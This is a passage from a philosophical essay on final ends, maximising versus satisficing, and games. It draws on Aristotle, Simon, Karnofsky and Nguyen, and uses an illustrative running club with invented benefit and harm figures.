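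Clark's main objection to Dewey is that people also disagree about final ends. Some men pursue money even when it damages their health. Others risk their lives to win a motor race, or give up their comfort to lead a revolution and rule as dictators. Each of them can use science to find the means to his end, but Clark does not see how studying those means could lead any of them to want something else. Dewey claimed that all honest men agree about murder and wanton cruelty, but Clark suspects that Dewey counted as honest only the men who agreed with him.

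Clark underestimates how often people change their ends once they know what harm the means will do. The man who damages his health making money may never have knowingly chosen to. He may have worked late one week, and then most weeks, and only learned at fifty that he had damaged his heart. But a man could know that the work was damaging his heart and still prefer the money, and Clark is right that no further fact about means has to change his mind.

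Dewey's answer to the regress is that people do not need to reach the end of it. To decide anything, they have to take for granted that some things matter, but they can examine those things on another occasion. A runner deciding what to do on Tuesday may assume that she wants to stay healthy. Ten years later she may ask how much of her health she would risk to climb a mountain, and then she will have to assume something else, perhaps that she wants to see more of the world before she is old.

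Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) argues that people can deliberate about their final ends, and not only about the means to them, by adjusting the ends to one another. They do this largely by making ends more specific. "Run as far as possible" might become "run as far as each of us can and still be fit for work on Monday", and then perhaps "run often enough that we keep seeing each other". The members reach these versions by considering other things they care about, such as their jobs and friendships, and none of these has to be the supreme end from which the rest follow.

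This is close to how people think. In Dewey's example, a man shopping for a suit has always wanted suits to be cheap and durable, and has never cared much about style. Now he needs one for job interviews. He can't just apply his old priorities, because he formed them for a different kind of life, and looking at the suits is part of how he finds out what he cares about now.

Mutual adjustment can also go wrong. The people in Lamb's story wanted pork, which required burning houses, so they made their ends fit together by building worse houses. Members of the club could likewise drop the friends who don't run, take jobs that leave their mornings free, and come to think of a limp as a sign of commitment. Their ends would then fit together better than most people's. So it is not enough for ends to agree with one another. Some of the things people go by have to be hard to adjust, as pain is, and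 as the wish to sleep indoors should have been in Lamb's story.

Schmidtz approaches the regress differently. His distinction between choosing an end and pursuing it, described earlier, allows people to have a reason for choosing a final end even though they do not pursue it as a means to anything further. Someone newly retired may badly need something to care about. She joins a choir and comes to love the music for its own sake. She practises for the music, and would sing worse if she kept thinking about her own morale. But she had a good reason to become someone who loves choral music, because her life would be better for it. Schmidtz calls the aim of having something to care about a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve it by coming to have other ends.

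This describes the running club better than a final end or mutual adjustment does. The members began counting kilometres because having something to aim at would help them, and counting laps or lamp posts might have helped just as much.

So the members can pursue the total wholeheartedly, even for its own sake, and still ask from time to time whether caring about it is good for them. If it is not, they may be unable to stop caring at will, but it would probably help to stop posting the total on Fridays.

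Schmidtz's account does not end the regress either, since one can still ask why it is good to have something to care about. That question is less troubling than most, because few people who have long had nothing to care about need the answer explained. A greater difficulty is that the reason for taking on an end does not always determine when one may give it up. A couple may have a child partly to give their lives more meaning. If parenthood then makes them miserable, they are not free to simply give it up, because a child now depends on them. By contrast, a member who stops counting kilometres lets nobody down, except perhaps a few friends.

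## Goals with no stopping point

The running club's members aim for as many kilometres as possible, so no Friday total is ever high enough. Aristotle thought people who live for money have the same problem. In the *Politics*, he asks whether getting wealth is part of managing a household, and his answer depends on how an art relates to its instruments.

An art pursues its own end without limit. A doctor, for example, tries to make a patient as healthy as possible. But the end limits the means. The doctor wants only as much of a drug as will cure the patient, and a larger dose may do damage. *On Aristotle's Natural Limit* (DesRoches, 2014) discusses how Aristotle applies this to wealth. The Athenian statesman Solon had written in a poem that no bound to riches has been fixed for man. Aristotle replies that true riches are instruments for use in a household or a state, and a household can use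 only so many of them.

A trader who wants coins for their own sake treats a means as an end, so he pursues money without limit, as a doctor pursues health. Aristotle thinks people slip into this easily because the trader and the household manager handle the same coins. Nobody could tell by looking at the money that the manager has a further end while the trader is only accumulating it. Similarly, a kilometre that someone runs for their health looks the same as one they run to increase a running total.

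Aristotle attributes the confusion to people being intent on living rather than on living well. Their desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them, and they use their other abilities to get those means. Courage ought to produce confidence and medicine ought to produce health, but such people treat both as ways to get rich. Aristotle also mentions Midas, whose prayer in the fable turned all his food into gold, and asks how something can be wealth if a man can have plenty of it and still starve.

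Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, explains why Aristotle thought money was so easy to overvalue. Money is good only for what it buys, and what it buys is good only for its use in living well, so money is two steps away from anything worth having for itself. Thakkar also quotes a later remark in the *Politics* that useful things, in excess, must either harm their owner or do him no good. A tenth cloak, for example, just takes up space. DesRoches points out that endless money-making also leaves less room for friendship and for acting on one's own account, which Aristotle thought people need in order to flourish, so the pursuit of money can harm people even if the money itself does not.

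Aristotle objected to only some profitable schemes. Thakkar notes that Aristotle tells with approval how the philosopher Thales cornered the local market in oil presses to show that philosophers could get rich if they wanted to. He most strongly criticises lending at interest, because it uses money to make more money, when the purpose of money is to help people exchange things they need.

### Whether wealth has a natural limit

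DesRoches argues that Aristotle's limit depends on his account of the good life, against scholars who have tried to explain the limit without ethics. If so, the same sort of limit applies to everyone capable of such a life, whatever they want. Many people today would object that there is no single good life from which to work out the amount. Someone who wants to see every country needs more money than someone who wants to grow vegetables, and she is not obviously greedier. This objection removes the common standard, but the traveller can still have more money than her purpose requires.

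A more serious objection is that an end limits the means used to pursue it only if there is a point at which more of those means would not help. One patient needs a limited amount of medicine, but someone who wants to cure as many strangers as possible can use all the medicine there is and all the money she can raise to buy it. Aristotle was thinking mainly of a household, whose needs are met fairly soon. The original running club has a similar limit, since running can only do so much for a few people's health. The club that runs to raise money for a children's hospital has no such limit as long as the hospital has sick children to treat.

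Aristotle was right that people should look for a stopping point in the end they pursue rather than in the instrument they use to pursue it, but some ends have no stopping point.

His limit also does little for many of the people who produced the wealth. DesRoches takes it to apply to the people Aristotle thought capable of a flourishing life, who were adult, free, male citizens. A master could stop at the amount of wealth that was good for him and still have worn out the slaves in his household who worked for it. Present-day proposals for a limit often have a different aim. *Limits to Wealth in the History of Western Philosophy* mentions the writer George Monbiot, who wants a maximum on personal wealth because of climate change. Such a maximum would protect outsiders, whether or not the rich would be happier with less.

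### The club in numbers

We can use invented numbers to show where the original club should stop. Let *g* be the number of kilometres each member runs in a week, and suppose running affects all members alike. Each kilometre brings 12 points of benefit. The harm from injuries is 0.1*g*² points, so it grows faster than the distance, as it might if tired legs get hurt more easily and have less time to heal. The net benefit to each member is then 12*g* − 0.1*g*².

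| Kilometres a week | Benefit | Harm | Net good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 40 | 200 |
| 40 | 480 | 160 | 320 |
| 60 | 720 | 360 | 360 |
| 80 | 960 | 640 | 320 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 0 |
| 140 | 1,680 | 1,960 | −280 |

The net good changes at a rate of 12 − 0.2*g* points per kilometre. At 20 kilometres a week, running a little further adds good at 8 points per kilometre. At 60 it adds nothing, and beyond 60 each extra kilometre does more harm than good. At 80 the members are as well off as they were at 40. At 120 the injuries cancel out the whole benefit, and beyond that the members would be better off not running at all.

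Someone who says that the running has "lost its justification" may mean that further running is unjustified, which is true past 60 kilometres, or that the whole practice is worse than nothing, which is true only past 120. Between those distances, people arguing about the goal can easily misunderstand each other. Suppose the members run 100 kilometres a week and one of them complains about her knees. The captain gives the poor reply described earlier, that she would be less healthy if she had never joined. He is right, by 200 points, but she would gain another 160 by cutting back to 60 kilometres. If she concludes from her knees that the club should disband, she makes the opposite mistake.

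The argument from purpose is about further running, so it applies from 60 kilometres onwards. The members will not find that point from the Friday total, because every kilometre adds the same amount to it. Even if they watch for injuries, they may notice late, because a tendon can be overused for months before it hurts.

### Enough good to outweigh any harm

The club's net good peaks because the harm grows faster than the benefit. Not every goal is like this. Suppose a research team can finish its work only if one member suffers a serious injury, which we count as a loss of 10,000 points. Each person who later uses the discovery gains 2 points. After 5,000 people have used it, the gains equal the loss, and with one more user they exceed it.

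The same reasoning works for any finite harm. If each user gains *v* points and the harm is *H* points, the total gain exceeds the harm once there are more than *H*/*v* users. Ten injuries, or a death, would only raise the number of users required. The team doesn't have to be sure of success either. If the work has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the discovery, the expected gain outweighs the injury as long as the discovery would have more than five billion users.

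This argument assumes that the value of the goal can grow without bound, that gains trade against harms at a fixed rate, and that the harm stays constant while the gains grow. The last condition is why the argument does not work for the original running club. Where all three hold, a leader who believes that the benefits of the cause will continue forever can grant that the followers are suffering terribly and still be sure that the total favours going on. He would only have to ask whether some less harmful means would work as well. Trotsky's goal of increasing human power over nature could be used in this way, and economists face a related difficulty when they ask how much one generation should save for all later ones.

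One way to block the argument is to put a ceiling on the goal's value. Suppose that the discovery, with *n* users, is worth 8,000 × *n*/(*n* + 1,000) points. It is worth 4,000 points with 1,000 users and 7,900 with 79,000, but it never reaches 8,000, so it can never outweigh an injury of 10,000. With enough users, it can still outweigh any injury of less than 8,000, so the ceiling rules out only the worst harms.

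Whether a ceiling makes sense depends on what it limits. It is reasonable for kilometres, because a high total can do a runner only so much good. It is much less reasonable for the good of separate people. The user who comes after 79,000 others gains as much from the discovery as the first user did, but under the ceiling her gain counts for almost nothing because so many people came before her. If the discovery is a cure for her disease, she could fairly object to that.

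Alternatively, one can deny that gains and harms trade at a fixed rate, and say that no number of trivial gains makes up for a ruined life. Most people probably believe something like this. But it seems better to ruin one life than to do nearly as much damage to a thousand, and better to damage those thousand than to do slightly less damage to a million. Enough of these steps lead to the conclusion that it is better to ruin one life than to cause a vast number of headaches. To reject one of the steps, one has to say that a certain harm to one person is worse than a slightly smaller harm to any number of people, and it is hard to explain why that would be true at one step and not at the step before.

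### Aiming at enough

A simpler solution is to choose a stopping point. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, which means searching until you find an option that is good enough, then taking it. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) gives the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers often come one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. So he fixes a price and takes the first offer that meets it.

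Simon argued for satisficing because choosing the best option demands too much of people. They would have to know all the possible outcomes, put a value on each, and rank them all. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could go in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for clearly won positions, he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred. A player who finds a way to force checkmate generally plays it without worrying whether there is another.

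The running club has similar reasons to satisfice. Real members do not know their own version of 12*g* − 0.1*g*², but a rough guess at "enough" loses them very little. In the example, any target from 50 to 70 kilometres a week gives each member at least 350 of the possible 360 points. Running as many kilometres as possible can lose them everything they have gained.

However, people tend to revise what they count as enough. Simon suggests that the level people aspire to rises when they find it easy to reach and falls when they find it hard. Members who manage 50 kilometres comfortably will soon aim for 55, then 60, so their goal will again have no stopping point. Their target should fall once running gets difficult, but Simon adds that persistent people respond to failure more by searching for new options than by lowering their standards. A persistent runner with a sore knee may try new shoes,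 then a knee brace, then painkillers.

Simon also considers choices among things that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and pleasant work, and can set a satisfactory level for each. The club could likewise count a week as good enough only if the members have run 40 kilometres and nobody is in pain. If the club sets a level for distance alone, satisficing protects the members only by luck.

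A maximiser can accept this part of Simon's case, since settling for enough is often the best that someone with little time and information can do. In 1984, in a symposium with Philip Pettit called *Satisficing Consequentialism*, the philosopher Michael Slote made the more radical argument that an act can be right because its results are good enough, even if the person could easily have done better. One of his examples is a hotel manager who finds a stranded family outside late at night and offers them a free cabin. She goes down the list until she finds one that is in good repair and large enough, and does not look for the best one. Pettit replied that a policy of satisficing can make sense, but that someone choosing between a better and a worse option has no reason to choose the worse if the better is just as easy to get.

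Ben Bradley developed a general objection along these lines in 2006. If a result only has to be good enough, then people are allowed to go out of their way to prevent a better one. Suppose the sponsored club decides that £5,000 is enough for the hospital. It has raised £5,200, and the treasurer has a cheque for another £1,000. If she tears it up, the hospital still gets enough, so on a simple satisficing view she has done nothing wrong.

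In other cases, someone prevents the better result by doing something terrible. Slater describes one of Tim Mulgan's examples in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023). A runaway trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. A bystander could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a man called Bob so that his body falls in front of it. Shooting Bob still saves ten of the eleven people, so if about nine-tenths of the possible good is enough, the bystander may shoot him. An ordinary consequentialist sometimes has to defend a killing because it led to the best result, but the satisficer has to defend this one even though the sandbag would have saved everyone.

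Chappell replies in *Willpower Satisficing* (2019) that satisficers misapply the idea of "enough", which should limit how much morality demands of a person. On this view, an act is permissible only if it does at least as much good as anything else the person could do without exceeding an acceptable burden. If she chooses to take on a greater burden, she must do as much good as she can with it.

The treasurer therefore has to bank the cheque, which is no more trouble than tearing it up. Slater explains the requirement about greater burdens with a case from Joe Horton. A collapsing building is about to crush two children, and a passer-by can save one or both of them, but either way his arms will be crushed. Plausibly, he is permitted to walk away, since losing the use of his arms is a great deal to ask. But if he goes in, he may not save just one child when he could save both with the same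 injury to himself.

Slater thinks this still permits too much. If Bob's bystander is not required to make any effort, and shooting Bob takes slightly less effort than pushing the sandbag, then shooting him is the best she can do at that level of effort, so the theory permits it. Chappell partly answers this by saying that how much effort morality can demand should depend on the situation, so that nobody may do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater argues that amendments to the theory either leave similar cases unresolved or make it too demanding again. The cases are far-fetched, but they suggest that shooting Bob is wrong for reasons that have little to do with how much good the bystander could have done for the same effort.

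For people who are harmed in pursuing a goal, the kind of burden matters more. Chappell measures burdens by the willpower an act takes, not by the loss of well-being. An idle person may find it very hard to start exercising, and Chappell counts that difficulty as a burden even though exercise is good for him overall. But a keen runner can seriously harm herself without needing any willpower. If the hospital gains more from her next run than she loses by it, Chappell's theory requires her to run on her bad ankle, since going out is easy for her. A reluctant runner with the same ankle might be allowed to stay at home. Chappell considers a mixed theory that would also count losses of well-being, but he does not adopt it, partly because it is hard to say how to balance the two.

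A fixed target doesn't prevent harm either. A club that settles on 130 kilometres a week as enough has a stopping point, but in the example above its members are worse off than if they had not exercised at all. Or the hospital may really need £5,000 for a machine, and the club may be unable to raise it without somebody getting hurt. The runners then know when they can stop, but they still have to decide whether to go that far.

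### Maximising an uncertain target

People can also maximise the wrong thing. Karnofsky (2022) warns effective altruists about this in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Karnofsky considered himself one, and was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such work.

Karnofsky argues that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure it is the right thing to maximise. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, which nobody can reliably define or measure. They disagree even about whether a future with more people would be better than one with fewer. Karnofsky thinks that someone who tries to derive every action from a best guess about the good risks becoming a bad friend, a bad partner and a narrow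 thinker. He also thinks that a movement of such people would be unusually dishonest if a fifth of them believed that their theory did not support keeping promises and telling the truth. That dishonest fifth, he adds, might make honesty less worthwhile for everyone else.

The harms he describes fall largely on the people in the movement and those close to them. They resemble the harms to the runners, but the runners' target, kilometres, plainly leaves out other things that matter. "The good" sounds as if it includes everything, so people pursuing it may be less inclined to check whether their idea of it does.

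One reply is that these people should maximise correctly. If losing friends and breaking promises make the world worse, or make the movement less effective, someone who really maximised the good would avoid them. If they don't make anything worse, it is unclear why they are a problem. Karnofsky agrees that they would be bad for most goals effective altruists might have. But he doubts that anyone can convince everyone in the movement by arguing for integrity, and an unconvinced minority can do a lot of damage. He also thinks honesty is good partly for its own sake, and would be uneasy with a conclusion against it even if the reasoning seemed sound.

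His other answer is that spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve. Many people who hear "do the most good" will apply it badly, so the world may get less good than if they had heard something more modest. Similarly, if the running club's captain told members to maximise their health, meaning every aspect of it, some might still run twice as far. A commenter on the essay connected this with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which considers whether, on a theory that people should produce the best results, it might be best for most of them to believe some other theory.

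Another commenter suggested that uncertainty makes maximising safer, because people who are unsure what is good tend to hedge. The club's numbers give this some support. Suppose the members think the harm is equally likely to be 0.1*g*² or 0.2*g*². If they ignore the worse possibility and run 60 kilometres, and the harm turns out to be 0.2*g*², the injuries cancel out all the benefit. If they consider both possibilities, the distance with the best expected result is 40 kilometres, which leaves each of them 160 points better off even in the worse case. So maximising correctly would make them more cautious. But they can hedge only against harms they have thought of. If the club is causing a member to slowly lose her friendships with people who don't run, and the formula leaves this out, being careful about injuries will not prevent it.

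In 2022 Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers, because most of them were moderate people with mixed values who talked about maximising more than they practised it. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors. Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he was more worried about maximising than before. He said he would keep most of the essay but make the part about avoiding the dangers less reassuring.

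He was right that this is a reason to worry about what people do with a goal. But it does not show that maximising the good would be a mistake for someone who knew what the good was and how to bring it about.

### When the goal already counts the harm

The original club could replace its goal with "as much net good for the members as possible". That is still a maximising goal, but someone who pursued it successfully would stop at 60 kilometres, because injuries count against the net good. The problem with the Friday total is that it leaves the injuries out. Many goals leave something out because they are *proxies*, simpler targets that people use when a purpose is hard to aim at directly. When a proxy harms the participants, someone can object by pointing to the purpose.

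A *complete objective* counts every good and harm that matters, including harm to the participants. Nobody has written one down, and Karnofsky's warning applies to anyone who claims to have done so. If a formula leaves out something that matters, it is not complete, even if its author says it is, and we can still correct it by appealing to its purpose. But if an objective really is complete, there is no further purpose that it could be failing to serve.

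The sponsored club shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the runners' benefits and injuries stay the same, and the hospital's patients gain 18 points from each kilometre. The total good is now 30*g* − 0.1*g*², which is greatest at 150 kilometres a week. A member who runs that distance gains the patients 2,700 points but is 450 points worse off than if she had never run. If she stopped at 60 kilometres, she would be 360 points better off than if she had never run, but the patients would gain only 1,080, so the total would fall from 2,250 to 1,440.

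The captain remembers what the running is for, and he has counted every injury. A member on crutches can still argue that he has the numbers wrong, and that a broken foot is worse than he thinks. If the numbers are right, she has to argue that no gain to the patients, however large, entitles the club to do this to her.

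## Games, where the goal is not the purpose

The captain of the sponsored club counts every good and harm before he decides how far anyone should run. Most people who pursue a goal consider much less, and sometimes they do better as a result. Someone who plays chess with a friend for pleasure tries to win, rather than choosing each move to please them both. They would probably enjoy the evening less if she didn't try to win. Games are the clearest case of a goal that people pursue wholeheartedly but adopt for the sake of something else.

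In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but may not walk over and drop it in, and a marathon runner wants to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi. Players accept rules that forbid the easier ways because they want the activity those rules make possible. The definition does not fit every game, since children playing make-believe may have no obstacles to overcome. Nguyen grants this in *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019) but thinks Suits described one important kind of play very well.

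In his 2020 book *Games*, Nguyen distinguishes the goal of a game from a player's purpose in playing it. Everyone on a climbing gym route has the goal of reaching the top, but one climber may climb it to train her footwork, another to enjoy moving gracefully, and a third to show off to his friends.

### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of play. In *achievement play*, people want to win, either for its own sake or for something that follows from winning, such as money or honour. In *striving play*, people take on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. This reverses the usual order, in which people put up with the means to get the end.

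Nguyen points out that whether someone is a striving player or an achievement player does not depend on whether she values the game for its own sake or for what she gets out of it. An Olympic sprinter may value winning as an end, and a professional poker player may value it only for the money, but both are achievement players because they play to win. Similarly, one striving player may love the struggle itself, while another may want it only for what it does for her, like someone who runs marathons for her health. The running club's members began as striving players of this second kind, because wanting kilometres got them to run, though they had no use for the kilometres themselves.

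Nguyen gives two arguments that people can try to win for the sake of the struggle rather than the win. He is answering sceptics who think that everyone who tries to win wants to win, and that talk of the struggle is a consolation for losers. The first argument is about racquetball, which he and his wife took up for health and enjoyment. Suppose they are evenly matched, and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he wanted above all to win, he should accept. But the lessons would spoil their matches, so it makes sense for him to refuse, even though he plays as hard as he can once on the court.

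The sceptic could reply that he does want to win, but wants good matches more. The second argument, about what Nguyen calls stupid games, is harder to answer that way. These games are fun only if people try to win, although the best part is failing. In one, everyone puts a paper bag on their head and stumbles around trying to pull off other people's bags. Players who lose their bags stand at the side and watch. Eventually one person is left groping for opponents who are no longer there, while the others try not to laugh. That person has won, and the funniest part is how long it takes them to realise it. Someone who cared only about winning wouldn't see the point of this game, even though trying to lose would spoil it.

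### How the goal takes over during play

A striving player cannot let her purpose, the struggle itself, guide every move. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, who was enjoying himself so much that he kept giving his father money to prolong the game. But adults who played like this would have to worry about winning too soon, and they could hardly feel that they were struggling desperately to win.

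Nguyen concludes that people can put their purpose out of mind for a while and treat winning as if it were a final end. He calls this *layered agency*. A person with lasting purposes sets up a temporary player inside herself, who cares only about winning and chooses the moves. Guided by her lasting purposes, she still decides whether to go on playing. She checks from time to time whether everyone is having fun, and she will stop at once for a fire alarm or a message from a friend in distress.

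The purpose still justifies the goal even when the player isn't thinking about the purpose. If someone asks why she moved her bishop, she can say she is trying to win, and if they ask why she wants to win, she can say that trying is fun. Relaxing works similarly. People find it hard to relax while reminding themselves to, so they do something else, such as a jigsaw.

People may not be able to make themselves really want something for this kind of reason. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagined a car salesman who takes a pill that makes him want moonroofs, because his enthusiasm will help him sell them. Later the salesman loses his job and is offered a discount on a car with a moonroof. Millgram thinks the salesman will remember why he took the pill and see no reason to pay for a moonroof, which suggests that he never really wanted one.

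Nguyen agrees about the salesman, who needed only to have the desire. A striving player also needs to act on hers, because she gets her struggle only by trying to win. Someone may therefore want a thing because it is worth having, because wanting it is useful, or because pursuing it is worthwhile. A striving player wants to win for the third reason. Winning was never worth much to her in itself, so if the pursuit stops being worthwhile, she has no other reason to go on.

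### When the game makes people miserable

Suppose a host with a roomful of awkward guests proposes charades. The guests split into teams, and soon each team badly wants to beat the other. If people then grow anxious and start to bicker, Nguyen observes, the host can simply call the game off. Winning comes to seem pointless, and nobody feels they have given up something valuable for the sake of peace. Or the host may be so competitive that he wins but makes everyone else miserable. As Nguyen puts it in his book, he has then achieved the goal of the game but failed in his purpose.

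The host's reason to stop comes from the purpose of the game, not the goal. If he wanted only to win, he would see a guest too upset to think as an opportunity. Because winning at charades isn't valuable in itself, he doesn't have to weigh it against the guest's misery.

This argument works only if the players' misery defeats their purpose, and players often have very different purposes. Kukla (2021), in *Sculpted Agency and the Messiness of the Landscape*, gives the example of someone's new girlfriend who joins a board game because she wants the group to accept her. She may be bored and feel left out, yet her purpose may require her to stay at the table.

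Kukla's main objection to Nguyen is that moral norms still apply during a game. Suppose a ten-year-old plays basketball to spend time with his father. If the boy feels humiliated by how badly he is doing, his father may need to stop blocking all his shots. In this case the humiliation probably defeats the purpose of playing. But Kukla's objection would still apply if the father's purpose were to toughen the boy up and humiliating him worked, because the objection rests on what the father owes his son, not on what the game is for.

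Kukla also describes a boxer who was clearly winning but stopped mid-round to wipe blood and sweat from her opponent's eye and give her a quick hug. The opponent had presumably agreed to the punches, but on Kukla's view a good sport still treats her as a person, not only as someone to beat.

### When winning matters in itself

Misery does not make winning pointless for everyone. Nguyen says that for some achievement players the goal is the purpose. A sprinter who simply wants to win an Olympic final has no further purpose that a torn hamstring could defeat. The injury still harms her, and she has to decide whether winning is worth it. For a poker player who wants the prize money, winning is a means. If the long nights ruin his health and he spends more on doctors than he wins, playing no longer serves his purpose, which gives him a reason to quit.

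Some players do not fit neatly into either group. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, points out that many golfers want to play under pressure. They want a certain kind of struggle, which makes them sound like striving players. But most people feel real pressure only if they have something to lose outside the game, such as their money or their career. The golfer Lee Trevino said that pressure is playing for five dollars with only two in your pocket. These golfers cannot have the struggle they want unless losing would hurt them, so a painful loss does not show that the game has failed in its purpose.

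Hurka also gives a reason why playing well might be worth some suffering. He argued in *Games and the Good* (2006), and still holds, that doing something difficult has value of its own, which he calls achievement. Business and just wars also allow for achievement, but its value is especially pure in games. Getting a ball into a hole is trivial, so whatever makes golf worthwhile must come from the process of playing.

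On this view, the harm a player suffers does not always reduce the value of what she is doing, and may even add to it. When a distance runner in one of Hurka's examples wills herself on through exhaustion, her pain helps make the race difficult, and the difficulty helps make finishing it an achievement. By the same reasoning, finishing a marathon on a bad knee is a greater achievement than finishing it on a good one. Hurka need not say that a runner should do this, since her knee matters too and she may want to run other races. But she can weigh the achievement against the injury, whereas the charades host had nothing to weigh against the harm.

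Nguyen, in *Defending Games*, replies that difficulty alone does not make a game worth playing. Many climbing guidebooks rate each route separately for difficulty and quality. Some easy climbs get four stars for quality and some hard ones get none, and many visiting climbers look for the highly starred routes. A board game critic gave one railway game 9.5 out of 10 and another of about the same difficulty 3.5. The philosopher John Tasioulas had already objected to Hurka that counting all the blades of grass on a lawn would be very difficult, but that this would not make it worth doing.

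Nguyen thinks that much of the value of playing lies in how it feels to act well, especially when one's abilities are only just equal to the task. Hurka answers that a novice on an easy climb can feel this as strongly as an expert on a hard one, so the novice would have no reason to improve. Nguyen accepts that the novice may be having the better experience. Hurka then imagines a machine that gives someone all the experiences of climbing a difficult rock face while they sit motionless. If the experience were most of what mattered, this would be nearly as good as climbing, but Hurka thinks it plainly isn't.

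Each view seems right about the other's weakness. It matters that the climber really gets up the rock, but it also matters what the climb is like. If only achieving the goal mattered, counting grass would be a good way to spend a summer. Neither view gives much reason to value the Friday total, since a kilometre counts the same whether a member runs it up a mountain or round a car park.

### How far the player can forget the purpose

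If the temporary player cares only about winning, the person with the lasting purposes has to notice when something has gone wrong. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”*, questions how separate these two layers are. She thinks players seldom seal themselves off as Nguyen describes. In her experience, even skilled and keen players pay attention to one another's feelings throughout. She suspects some players who do lose themselves in the game have slipped into achievement play and now really care about winning.

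Camp also thinks that habits of play can outlast the game. She hates Monopoly partly because playing it reveals that she can enjoy ruining other people. A parent who plays it only to placate a whining child may become quicker to notice chances to exploit people who are short of money.

Hurka doubts that the two layers can operate at the same time when a game demands everything a player has. He describes the basketball player Kawhi Leonard taking a last-second shot that could decide a play-off series. Leonard has to concentrate on the rim and a defender's outstretched hand, and he might miss if he stopped to reflect on how he was playing.

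Nguyen (2023), in *Games Unlike Life*, agrees with Camp that people often let outside concerns affect how they play. He now suggests that many players move back and forth between the two layers, absorbed most of the time but occasionally looking up at the other players. If a friend is floundering, a player may decide not to take a resource whose loss would leave the friend with nothing to do for the rest of the game. This also avoids Hurka's difficulty, since the player does not have to concentrate and reflect at the same time. Nguyen admits that some players never look up and may not notice that their friends are having a terrible time.

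Nguyen still thinks the layers are separate in one important way, because reasons from ordinary life can always call a game into question, but reasons from the game have no force outside it. He can ask why he is trying to wreck his wife's plans in a card game, and answer that they both enjoy it. But when he cooks her dinner, he does not have to reconcile this with wanting to wreck her plans in the game. He may tire his opponents during a game by making the position complicated, but he would not tire a friend beforehand by asking them to explain Hegel's ontology, as someone who really cared about winning might.

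Nguyen's reply is convincing about which reasons a striving player has, but Camp is worried about what people keep caring about. At work on Monday, a member of the running club may still think about the total, even though she has no reason to and the purpose can give her an excellent reason to stop.

Absorption also makes harm harder to notice. Hurka mentions that distance runners often get through pain by distracting themselves from it. That may help them finish a race, but runners also rely on pain to tell when they have injured a tendon. In *Games and The Fluidity of Layered Agency*, Ferrero (2021), who largely agrees with Nguyen, says that absorption needs circuit-breakers so that people drop what they are doing in an emergency. But a tendon usually wears out too gradually to feel like an emergency. Ferrero also mentions players who get stuck in a game that has ended or should have ended.

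Most games make this less likely because they end. After a couple of hours somebody wins, and the players can ask whether they want to play again. The running club posts its total on Friday and starts on the next one the following morning, so its members never reach a point where they have to decide whether to continue.

Nguyen's *The Score* (January 2026), a book for general readers, contrasts the scores in games with the metrics and rankings that institutions use. A game's score gives people a goal they can try out for an evening, for the experience of pursuing it. An institution's metrics can instead lead to the value capture mentioned earlier, and an employee who dislikes what a sales target is doing to her can't drop it the way a player can stop playing a game.

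## When a measure takes the place of its purpose

An employer sets a sales target because telling a salesperson to "treat the customers well and keep the firm going" gives them little to act on day to day. Many purposes are hard to act on directly. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) says that fitness, to him, means feeling good in his body, doing complicated physical things with ease, and losing the clumsy feeling he gets from too much time at a laptop. He can't consider all of that every time he chooses between the stairs and the lift, but he can wear a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, and try to take more of them.

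The step count is then a proxy for fitness. Large organisations need proxies even more than individuals do, because people in them have to compare things they have never seen. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide treated them equally, but only local people could say how much land that was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a clerk in a distant office can use acres to compare plots without seeing them, but two plots of equal acreage may support different numbers of people.

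### Value capture

Value capture, mentioned earlier, occurs when a proxy replaces the purpose it stands for. Nguyen gives three conditions for it.

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. She is in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of one of those values, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

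A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, and looked forward to operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley both wore Fitbits. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they did this because they had a clear number for steps and nothing comparable for friendship, not because they had decided that steps mattered more.

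He contrasts them with someone who also aims for a step count each day, but who pauses after a few months to ask whether she is happier and whether her body is working better. If so, she carries on. If not, she drops the step count or adds other goals. On a given day she might behave exactly as Shelley does, but she has not been captured, because she still judges the step count by whether it serves her original purpose.

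People can also keep describing their values as before while using a metric to settle every practical question. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about wisdom, yet judge each of his papers by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. Asking the running club's members what they did the last time their knees hurt would reveal more than asking what the running is for, since most of them would still say "health".

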